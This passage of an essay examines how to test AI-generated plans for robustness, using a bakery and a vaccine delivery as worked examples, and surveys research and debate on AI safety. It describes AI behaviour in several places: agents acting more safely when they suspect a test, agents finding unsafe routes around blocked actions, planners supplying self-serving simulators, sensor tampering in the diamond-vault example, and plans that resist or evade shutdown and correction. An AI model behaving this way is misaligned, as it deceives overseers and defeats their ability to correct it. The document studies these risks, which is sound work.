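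The paired requests have a precedent in *PlanGuard* (2026), for which Chen, Miao and colleagues constructed pairs of robot tasks that differed in one factor, either the instruction or something in the surroundings that made the task hazardous. They collected plans for these tasks from six planners and used them to train a small model that classifies a whole plan as safe or unsafe. The same pairs could also show which planners respond to the hazard.

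Their detector quickly checks a plan before the robot moves. It looks for dangers that arise only from a combination of steps, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove. The larger of its two versions was right about 87 per cent of the time on tests with equal numbers of safe and unsafe plans. If only one plan in a hundred were unsafe, and the detector had the same error rate on safe and unsafe plans, only about one alarm in 16 would be correct. That may still be good enough for choosing which plans to examine more thoroughly.

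### How many runs are enough?

The bakery has so few kinds of week that one can work out the percentages by hand. For most plans, the tester has to draw a sample. If a plan fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *N* independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)^N.

A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that a plan's failure rate is below 1 per cent needs 299 runs without a failure. This is the smallest number of runs that a plan failing exactly 1 per cent of the time would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance of passing *N* runs is 0.99^*N*, which is at most 0.05 when *N* is at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1. (The Beta distribution that Percassi and colleagues used gives 298.) If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in all for the same confidence, and if two fail, 628.

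If a plan's failure rate, p, is small, ruling it out with 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 3 ÷ p runs without a failure. That is about 3,000 runs for a failure rate of one in a thousand and about three million for one in a million. The baker's plan, which fails in exactly 1 per cent of weeks, would fail at least once in 300 runs about 95 per cent of the time.

A long list of outcomes also requires more runs. If the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in showing that each of 20 unwanted outcomes is rare, the risk of being wrong about at least one may be much higher. Cutting the risk to 0.25 per cent for each outcome keeps the total below 5 per cent but raises the number of runs needed to about 600. The tester can use the same runs for all 20 outcomes. The effect of freezing an instruction is often easier to assess. In 300 runs, the baker would run out about three times with the full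 plan and about 62 times with the count frozen, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a similar inference about driverless cars in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They conclude that a car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. This inference is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without a failure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also point out that the result may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

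### Proof instead of samples

Because of such problems, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to rely on more than tests. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's output would affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system or its output meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Running the bakery plan through 300 random weeks would rank at about level 3. They consider a guarantee strong only at level 8 or above, where one can calculate how much remains untested after a limited number of runs.

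A proof covers every case in the world model, but not cases missing from the model or outcomes missing from the specification, such as the purchasing service's access to the account.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for such tests. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a competition for a team to build specialised AI for the tools because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. ARIA decided to broaden the tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its correctness.

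By May 2026, ARIA had moved £18 million to the tools. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised statement of aims, Ammann reports that international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It still intends to model physical systems such as power grids, and to express some specifications as a limit on the probability of harm relative to a baseline of doing nothing. Software is a sensible place to start because a firewall's possible inputs are much easier to describe than everything a flour supplier might do.

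### Simulating a world with other people in it

Both sampling and proof depend on a model of the world. Language models can supply one for almost any plan, since they can read a description of a situation and an action and predict what comes next. How far to trust them depends on the setting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to imitate several text environments. They then had seven larger models attempt tasks in the original environments and in the imitations, and replayed the steps from the imitations in the originals. The averages for one of the simulators were:

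| Environment | Next response predicted exactly | Success in the original | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 99.9% | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| Text adventure | 70.6% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Online shop | 79.1% | 30% | 22% | 20% |

The measured accuracy for the text adventure was low partly because correct predictions in different words counted as errors. The shop was harder to simulate because its search results vary widely, and agents did noticeably worse in the simulated shop than in the original. A tester could therefore reject a plan that would have worked.

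Small errors in a simulation also accumulate. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that one type of simulator passed 96.8 per cent of consistency checks in the first five steps and 91.7 per cent after step 25. For a more conventional type, the figures were 96.1 and 89.4 per cent. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models predicted a computer's next state well but quickly got worse when simulating whole procedures. Giving them online tutorials to consult helped, especially in longer simulations.

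Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that always succeeds in the model should succeed in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. If the bakery simulator has up to a 1 per cent chance of going wrong each day, a five-day plan that never fails in the simulator is guaranteed only about a 95 per cent chance of success in reality. The simulator's errors could therefore make the plan fail about 5 per cent of the time, several times the 1 per cent failure rate that the 300 runs were meant to rule out.

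Prediction is much harder when other people are acting too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and all the orders then take effect together. A language model trained on past games predicted the entire next board correctly 65 per cent of the time when it was given everyone's orders, but only 21 per cent of the time when it was given one player's. In the phases where units move and fight, its accuracy was 31 per cent with everyone's orders and 2 per cent with one player's, which is no better than assuming that the other players would do nothing. Larger models were hardly more accurate.

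Plans made in these simulators tended to look better than they were. In one experiment, an agent considered up to ten moves and chose the one with the best predicted result. When the simulator lacked the other players' orders, the predicted gain rose as the agent considered more moves, but the real gain did not. This kind of search favours moves whose value the simulator overestimates. A tester therefore shouldn't assess a plan in the simulator used to choose it.

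Ni and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on freezing. They changed one player's orders and looked at cases where this made no difference to the next board. Without the other players' orders, their trained models still predicted a difference in 52 to 60 per cent of these cases, at least partly because they imagined different moves for the other players. When the models saw those orders, the figure fell to around 30 per cent. (It rose from 40 to 83 per cent for GPT-6-Sol, which had no special training for the game.)

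A bakery simulator with this fault might make the mill more helpful whenever the baker counts her sacks, which would make counting look more useful than it is. The tester can reduce the problem by giving the simulated people the same rules of behaviour and the same random events in both runs. The tester can't also fix their actions, because a mill has to respond when it receives a larger order. The tester could also freeze an instruction that can't matter, such as one to write the count in blue ink. Any change in the outcome would then be due to simulator error, and the tester could ignore effects no larger than that.

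A tester can check the plan against everything people might plausibly do, instead of predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the world model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set. This is like the worst-case test that Chrpa and Karpas used for submarines and ships, and both cover only the behaviours that the tester lists.

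One objection is that the world is too complex to model. One reply is that any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Another is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. The second reply works best for plans that depend on foresight. A plan that adapts as it goes, as a torpedo corrects its course when it drifts off target, may succeed in a world that its planner couldn't have simulated.

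### When the planner supplies the simulator

When only an advanced AI can model the relevant part of the world, the tester may have to use a simulator produced by the same system that wrote the plan. The plan and the simulator could share a mistake. If both wrongly treat the wholesaler as open on Sundays, the plan will send the baker there on Sunday and the simulator will show her coming back with flour. A system trying to get its plan accepted could also deliberately produce a simulator that makes the plan look better than it is.

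The best protection is a simulator that others can check. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that learns unfamiliar games by writing a program to simulate each one. A separate program checks that the simulation reproduces everything observed in previous attempts. When the agent carries out a plan, another program compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. The agent could still bypass this check because it had direct access to the game.

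The baker could do something similar with last year's stock records if the AI system hasn't seen them, but old records can't show how the mill will react to an arrangement that the bakery has never tried. Once she starts to follow the plan, she could also compare the simulator's predictions with what happens. An adaptive plan should allow many different weeks, so she would stop only if something happened that occurred in none of the simulated weeks, rather than at the first difference.

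A program that has passed such checks can be very useful for planning. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that, in a small test environment, plans made with a verified program scored 7.5, the same as plans made with the environment itself. A simple rule that used no model scored 5.0. Plans made with a language model as the simulator scored zero, but this planning covered only two steps ahead instead of three, and any unreadable reply from the language model counted as "nothing happens".

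A simulator that nobody can verify can still help to rule out bad plans. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a method that treats the simulator's predictions as beliefs that may be wrong, and commits to a plan only on facts that have been checked in the environment. An error in the simulator then mostly wastes time. If a simulator predicted that the wholesaler opens on Sundays, for example, the baker could ring to check before relying on it.

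### The diamond and the camera

Even an accurate simulator may mislead the tester. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault in which an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a given series of actions. The AI looks for actions whose predicted videos people like. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a picture of the diamond.

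Testing for robustness makes this problem worse. A plan that protects the diamond may fail against a clever thief or in a power cut. But a plan that makes the camera show an old recording will produce a good video however many thieves come, so it may score higher. If the baker's plan let the purchasing service update her stock list, "the list shows enough flour" could easily be more robust than "there is enough flour".

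The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't work out what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people know the right answer. Training might produce what they call a *direct translator*, which converts the information in the predictor into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give identical answers in every training case that people judge correctly, and where people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator.

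One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers varied more, because a human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks right. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a dishonest reporter varies its answers by picking at random among the situations that would fit the video.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues later proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no training that gives a system feedback and depends only on its behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. Such training could equally produce a system that says what its evaluators would mark as true. The theorem doesn't show that this is likely, and it leaves open methods that look inside the system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which signals inside language models indicated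 whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading.

The difficulty is smaller if the simulator is an ordinary program, because the program has a variable for the diamond's position that the tester can read directly. But the program will include only the kinds of tampering that its author thought of. With a learned simulator, the tester's best option at present is probably to check several independent signs of the same outcome, such as the stock list, the weight of the storeroom's contents and the number of loaves sold. Christiano and colleagues advise using many sensors but doubt that this will be enough against very capable systems, which might find ways to make all of them give false readings.

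### Delegates that notice the test

The purchasing service in the baker's plan might itself be an AI agent. The tester could connect it to simulated suppliers and watch what it buys, but the agent might behave differently if it detected the simulation.

There is some evidence from robot control that language models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks in simulation and checked their reasoning for signs of suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs where it showed suspicion and in 39 per cent of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they were suspicious. This doesn't prove that suspicion made them more careful, since some tasks may look both more artificial and more obviously dangerous. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the right answer might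 be to refuse to pour a liquid, but it still poured it.

Realistic tests help, and so does counting suspicious runs separately. A safer method is to replace the service in the test with one that does the worst its permissions allow, so that the result does not depend on how the real service behaves when tested. A service with full access to the baker's account could empty it. If she instead gives it a prepaid card with enough money for 15 sacks of flour, she can lose at most that amount. The limit makes the plan less robust only if emergency flour is more expensive.

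Limits on an outcome, like this one, are more dependable than bans on particular actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one experiment with agents that handled transactions. Even though 94 per cent of their unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Each block was in effect a disturbance, and the unsafe outcome often occurred anyway. The reviewers note that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

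### Plans too vague to run

A simulator can't run a vague step like "keep an eye on the flour" until someone specifies what the baker will do. One way to make a plan precise is to translate it into a formal language. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models turn plans in ordinary English into formal descriptions of the possible states and how each step changes them. A conventional program then checked whether the steps led to the goal. The program couldn't read 7 per cent of GPT-5's translations. It gave the right result for 96 per cent of the rest, or about 89 per cent of all the plans. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans itself, with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

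Others can inspect and repeat the formal check, but it is reliable only if the translation is accurate. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check but did not fully capture the plan's meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite another benchmark, on which only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. They found no system that provides formal guarantees for an agent's whole task, as opposed to single actions or short sequences.

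Translating a vague plan only once also hides its vagueness, because the translator has to fill the gaps. It would be better to have several people or models interpret the plan independently and run every version. One reader might take "keep an eye on the flour" to mean a daily count, and another a glance at the shelf. If the flour lasts in one version and runs out in the other, the choice of reader should be included in the set of disturbances, along with late lorries.

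As a baseline, the tester should also give each reader the goal without the plan, because a capable baker may do equally well when someone just asks her not to run out.

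## Does a high robustness score mean that a plan is dangerous?

The baker's plan gets her enough flour in 99 per cent of weeks, and nobody would call it dangerous for that reason. Some writers on AI think harder targets are different. They argue that a plan that would reliably cure cancer would probably do terrible harm along the way, whoever wrote it.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a conversation that Raemon retold in partly fictional form in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Wentworth imagined a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve choosing actions for their results and acquiring resources, because both help with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value. Human values are complicated, so a plan is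 unlikely to respect them unless something selected it for that. Wentworth stressed that he had described only a list of plans, without any agent choosing one.

Raemon doubted that a cautious researcher reading the plans could always tell which ones were harmful and reject them, and thought the researcher would have to read a great many to find a good one. Wentworth agreed. He thinks that hardly any possible plans work and that most of those that do involve seizing power, whereas people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

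Rob Bensinger turned the argument into a thought experiment in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that can be written in a formal language, weighted by length. The plan is known only to succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the running of a copy of a human brain as software at high speed. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Success would usually require building up knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things, and would be more likely if the plan also included gathering resources and removing threats. People are made of usable matter, depend on food, water and air that could be used for something else, and might build a rival AI. He allows that some successful plans would be safe, but thinks the vast majority would not.

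Gathering resources and removing threats can make a plan more robust. If Bensinger is right, demanding a higher success rate for a hard task should make the plans that meet it more dangerous on average.

The writer Veedrac reached a similar conclusion through a story. A developer asks a language model, which only predicts text, how to get a lot of paperclips. It suggests buying them online. When she asks for something more creative, it writes a short program that asks a language model for strategies and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. She reads the program but doesn't run it. If she had run it, it might have crashed or placed unwanted orders. But one of the queries might have produced code to coordinate the others, and the program might have grown into a system that handled its own errors, spread to other computers and reorganised itself to get more paperclips.

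The model in the story writes the program because the program is a good answer. It doesn't have to want paperclips or want to become an agent. Veedrac argues that a system that gives extremely good answers to general questions puts dangerous things within reach, and that agents are only the most convenient of them. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling a different model. If she asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, it may help her invent self-copying machines that somebody else could use to kill everyone.

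Robustness contributes to the danger here, because error handling is part of the reason the result is a catastrophe rather than a crash. But the story also assumes that the model selects the answer that yields the most paperclips, rather than, for instance, the one the developer would be happiest with after thinking it over.

### Who draws the plan?

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on why AI systems might seek power, made this objection in January 2026. He argues that nothing can be inferred about danger from the set of possible plans until someone specifies how a planner selects from it, though he doesn't argue that powerful AI is safe. In his example, he stands in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The doors prevent him from having both, but they don't determine which fruit he gets.

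Turner distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals an AI might have would give it reasons to do similar things, such as gaining power. Wentworth and Bensinger claim that most *plans* that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Bensinger's random draw weights plans by length and keeps only those that succeed. This is one selection rule among many, so the draw isn't neutral. A planner that is averse to lying would follow another rule and end up with different plans.

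According to Turner, the world does determine the *alignment tax*, the difference in success rate between the best plan of any kind and the best safe plan. If no safe plan can succeed, the danger comes from the task. If safe plans succeed just as often and are easy to find, any danger comes from the planner. Between these extremes, the planner's way of choosing determines whether it accepts the lower success rate of a safe plan.

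The proportion of successful plans that are dangerous matters a good deal, but it doesn't settle which kind a planner will pick. Suppose a million plans would succeed and only 1,000 of them are safe. A planner that chose uniformly at random would pick a dangerous plan 99.9 per cent of the time. If it were instead 10,000 times as likely to pick any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, which amounts to about 13 bits of selection, it would pick a safe plan about 91 per cent of the time. But if only one successful plan in 10³⁰ were safe, the planner would need about 100 bits of selection just to make the odds even.

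A reader of Turner's argument made a similar point about gas in two connected containers. When someone closes the opening between them, the gas will almost certainly be divided nearly equally, because very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55 per cent on one side. A device that opened and closed fast enough could in principle let particles through in only one direction, but for an ordinary door, counting the arrangements is a good enough explanation. The reader had no firm view on whether AI is like the ordinary door, but thought that showing it isn't would take more than pointing out that a different planner is possible. Turner thought that training hard for success might produce planners that select dangerous plans, partly because there are so many such plans.

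The disagreement then is about the planners that people build. Bensinger thinks that current methods are on track to produce systems whose plans resemble random draws more than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* replied that neural network training favours simple solutions, so even a random draw would have to come from those. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that AI systems acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't give early humans the aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

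In response to arguments from human data, Bensinger correctly points out that a system can model people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't resemble a cloud. But the plans language models write for holidays and robots look like plans that people have written, so they are clearly not random draws from all the plans that would work. This is good evidence for tasks that people already know how to do, but much weaker evidence for whole-brain emulation, because there are no successful human plans for it that a model could learn from.

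### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo tested Wentworth's argument by changing the task. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with each of the following:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
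- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure in each case, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without hurting anyone. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. He wanted to know what made curing cancer one of the dangerous cases.

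One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. A chess program can only output chess moves, so it has no way to drug its opponent. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. Another commenter thought a trading program might build a billion-dollar company fairly safely, but that selling a real product against established competitors would be less safe, because a system that can outwit competitors isn't far from realising it could outwit people in general.

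Others pointed out that a sufficiently powerful system would be dangerous even if someone asked it only to win at chess. Ngo replied that he was asking about the *first* system able to do each task. Humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis, and he suggested that this was because their intelligence is directed more at building civilisations than at mathematics. AI systems might acquire these abilities in the opposite order. (A reader objected that humans may simply have cared less about the Riemann hypothesis, so the fair comparison would be with a history in which proving it was humanity's main goal.)

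Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a way to adapt a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

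The Riemann hypothesis has a history in debates about AI risk. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI agent asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Nothing like that happened. When Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026, it found a lesser result, and Anthropic reports that Claude recommended having a human number theorist check the work.

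Ngo's guess about this task was therefore right. An AI system that doesn't seize power can solve a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for 167 years. The proof also shows that a rare output need not be dangerous. Hardly any text of that length proves the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof would get an enormous score on Yudkowsky's rarity formula, but it only establishes a theorem.

The result is much weaker evidence about companies and cancer, because a proof doesn't need robustness. Nothing that happens after someone writes a proof can make it false. Mathematicians don't yet understand this proof, but they can trust it because Lean has checked it. There is no such check for an incomprehensible plan to found a company. The result fits the suggestion that isolation from the world matters, but it doesn't show where the danger begins for tasks that aren't isolated.

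The score also doesn't show how close the same system is to doing riskier things. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods to work for anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding would test robustness better than solving a mathematical problem, because guests and caterers can disrupt the plan.

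### Three vans and a few stoats

A tester who called every highly robust plan dangerous and every fragile one safe would misjudge some plans, and examples are easy to construct.

A clinic needs vaccine by Friday, and the health service plans to send a van from each of three depots, each carrying all the doses the clinic needs. Each van breaks down on 10 per cent of trips, independently of the others, so at least one arrives 99.9 per cent of the time. Without the plan, the clinic gets nothing. The robustness and the margin over the baseline are both close to their maximum, yet the only side effects are that the vans use some fuel and another clinic gets a few spare doses.

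A plan to release a few stoats on an island where flightless birds nest would pass the same tester's check. Suppose the stoats usually die out, but in 5 per cent of cases they breed and wipe out a bird that lives nowhere else. The plan's robustness for extinction is only 5 per cent. But extinction is permanent, so it has to happen only once. If 50 people tried the plan, one after another, the bird would have a 92 per cent chance of going extinct.

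In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) raise the same concern about AI systems that do years' worth of scientific work, because such systems would have many opportunities to take irreversible, catastrophic actions. With 1,000 opportunities, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent, even though no single step would look like a robust way of causing one.

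To estimate danger, the tester needs to multiply the plan's margin for each outcome by how bad that outcome would be, and add the results. The vans have a huge margin for something good, while the stoats have a small margin for something terrible. Robustness still matters, since a plan that wiped out the bird 95 per cent of the time would be 19 times as harmful on average as the stoats. But it measures only how strongly a plan pushes towards an outcome, so the same three vans would get the same score if they delivered poison just as reliably.

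### Every interference except ours

For safety, the most important disturbance is a person who sees where a plan is leading and tries to stop or change it. Unlike a breakdown or bad weather, this interference is deliberate.

Soares's laser-like plans correct for anything that would throw them off course, including people shutting down the AI system or giving it a new target. So people are asking for a plan that corrects for every interference except theirs, which Soares considered a very unnatural thing to want. Such a plan must withstand a competitor's attempt to block it but yield to the same attempt by an operator.

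Yudkowsky thought this was a good explanation of why *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, is so hard to achieve. He believes it runs against what makes a plan powerful and isn't just a separate feature that designers have to add. He recalled a workshop where people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down but wouldn't manipulate them into doing so, and found a flaw in every proposal. He was also unimpressed by some published solutions. In the kind he described, a system learns only from situations it has experienced and can't imagine new ones, so if its designers never train it on being shut down, it never learns to avoid shutdown. Such a solution wouldn't help with a system that can plan for events it has never seen.

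In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the thinking that finds a way round a technical obstacle also finds ways round a programmer's restrictions when they get in the way of the objective. They expect an exception made for restrictions to be fragile. Barnett and Gillen argue similarly that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. An operator who cancels the system's budget may be an obstacle much like a supplier who runs out of steel.

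Barnett and Gillen don't conclude that constraints are impossible, and they give a way to distinguish them from goals about outcomes. Let *a* be a system's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether it achieved its goal. The goal is about outcomes if

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε,

where I is mutual information, here measured once *s* is known, and ε is a small number. If you know that the vaccine is at the clinic on Friday, learning which van brought it tells you almost nothing more about whether the plan succeeded. For a constraint *c*, the roles are reversed:

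I(s; c | a, s₀) ≤ ε,

where s₀ stands for the early states. If you know that the coordinator cancelled the delivery and the drivers turned back, learning where the doses ended up doesn't help you decide whether the drivers obeyed.

A plan can have both a goal and constraints, but Barnett and Gillen warn that simple constraints have loopholes. A system that must not make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Similarly, a plan could obey every cancellation but keep the coordinator from learning anything that would make her want to cancel.

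Corrigibility may also be less unnatural than Yudkowsky thinks. Couriers get past obstacles all day and still turn back when the office tells them to. Two readers who tried to summarise the dispute imagined Ngo or Shah arguing that training already reaches a very narrow target, coherent English, which a random neural network wouldn't produce. On this argument, it isn't clear why a system that is both effective and corrigible should be so much harder to reach. Another reader questioned the analogy with people, who may accept correction mainly because their pay and status depend on it. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is possible, but that it doesn't come by default and would take more understanding than people are likely to have in time.

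### When the baker changes her mind

It may also be a mistake to treat human correction as interference, because people's objectives change as they act. Suppose the baker sees on Wednesday that her rye bread is selling out while her wheat loaves go stale, and decides she wants rye flour instead. If the target is for her to have what she wants by Saturday, a plan that delivers all the wheat flour despite her objections fails. Her change of mind is information that the plan has to respond to in order to succeed.

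Researchers have designed systems that treat people's behaviour as evidence of what those people want. One participant in the debate about corrigibility thought that these systems cast some doubt on Yudkowsky's claim, since they can plan effectively and still accept many kinds of correction, at least for a while. The usual objection is that once such a system has learned everything it can about someone's wishes, it has no reason to follow an instruction that conflicts with its own estimate.

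Changing objectives weaken that objection, because there is always something new to learn, but they don't remove it. A system that starts with the wrong rule for interpreting people will also misinterpret their corrections. And if the target changes with the baker's wishes, one way to reach it reliably is to persuade her to want whatever is already in the storeroom. To prevent that, somebody would have to specify which influences on her wishes are acceptable.

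### Scoring accidents and corrections separately

With a single robustness score, a plan scores higher for resisting cancellation as well as for resisting breakdowns. Two disturbance sets would be better, one for accidents and one for attempts to stop or change the plan by people entitled to do so. A good plan should still reach its target after nearly all the accidents, but after hardly any of the attempts to stop it. No one appears to have tested this on real plans, but the vaccine delivery example shows some of what would happen.

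Suppose a cancellation reaches each driver with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. In 1 per cent of weeks, a clerk also cancels the delivery by mistake, which counts as an accident. Four versions of the plan then score as follows:

| Plan | Vaccine arrives despite accidents | Vaccine arrives despite a genuine cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| One van | 89.1% | 4.5% |
| Three vans | 99.0% | 12.9% |
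| Three vans, with a replacement for any that fails to arrive | 99.999% | 99.9% |
| The same, but a dispatcher can recall every van and stop the replacements | 99.0% | 5.0% |

Even simple redundancy makes the delivery harder to stop. A single van arrives after a cancellation only if the driver misses the message and the van doesn't break down, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent. With three vans, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.955³, or 12.9 per cent.

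The replacement rule has a much larger effect. Its author meant it for breakdowns, but a van that turns back after a cancellation also fails to arrive, so the depot sends another, whose driver hasn't heard the message. Soares's problem thus appears in a plan with no intelligence or ill will behind it. If the tester freezes the rule so that the depots send only the original vans, the right-hand figure falls from 99.9 to 12.9 per cent, which shows that the rule causes the resistance.

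In the last version, a cancellation goes to the dispatcher, who misses it 5 per cent of the time. The plan is again easy to stop, but it is about one percentage point less robust to accidents because the dispatcher also obeys the clerk's mistakes. This loss is a small alignment tax in Turner's sense. The benefit would not show up in a single score. If genuine cancellations made up 5 per cent of all weeks, the third plan would score almost 100 per cent and the fourth about 94, so the tester would choose the third plan, which nobody can cancel.

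The separate scores also have weaknesses. A driver can't tell the clerk's mistake from a genuine cancellation, so making the plan better at ignoring mistakes may make it worse at obeying cancellations. Requiring a password to cancel would help, but someone who forgot it couldn't stop the delivery.

A plan can also be hard to stop without resisting anything. If the drivers have no phones, the vaccine arrives 99.9 per cent of the time whether or not anyone cancels it, and the plan has no response for the tester to freeze. Whether this matters depends on the outcome. The stoat plan doesn't resist correction either. Anyone can call it off before the release, but afterwards it may be too late. The tester should therefore report how well corrections work at different times, and especially the last moment at which they still work.

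Resistance to correction isn't always bad either. Ulysses told his crew to ignore any orders he gave while the Sirens sang, and a plan that those orders could change would have failed him. The tester has to decide whose instructions count, and when, before she can say which score should be low.

A more serious weakness is that the test adds a cancellation to each run, whether or not anyone would have made one. A plan that keeps the coordinator ignorant, or persuades her that nothing is wrong, could obey every cancellation in the test and never receive one in practice. To catch this, the tester can give the simulated coordinator a good reason to cancel, such as a broken refrigerator at the clinic, and count how often she cancels with the plan and without it. If she cancels much less often with the plan, something in it may be keeping her from learning about the problem.

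The vaccine example also makes the exception look easier than it would be for the plans that worry Yudkowsky, because cancellation takes only one form in the example. A system that reasons about new obstacles as they arise has to recognise corrections that nobody listed. For instance, the drivers might refuse to load the vans, which a rule to obey the dispatcher doesn't cover. The system should stop and find out what they know if they suspect that the vaccine is contaminated, but it should perhaps hire different drivers if they are on strike over pay.
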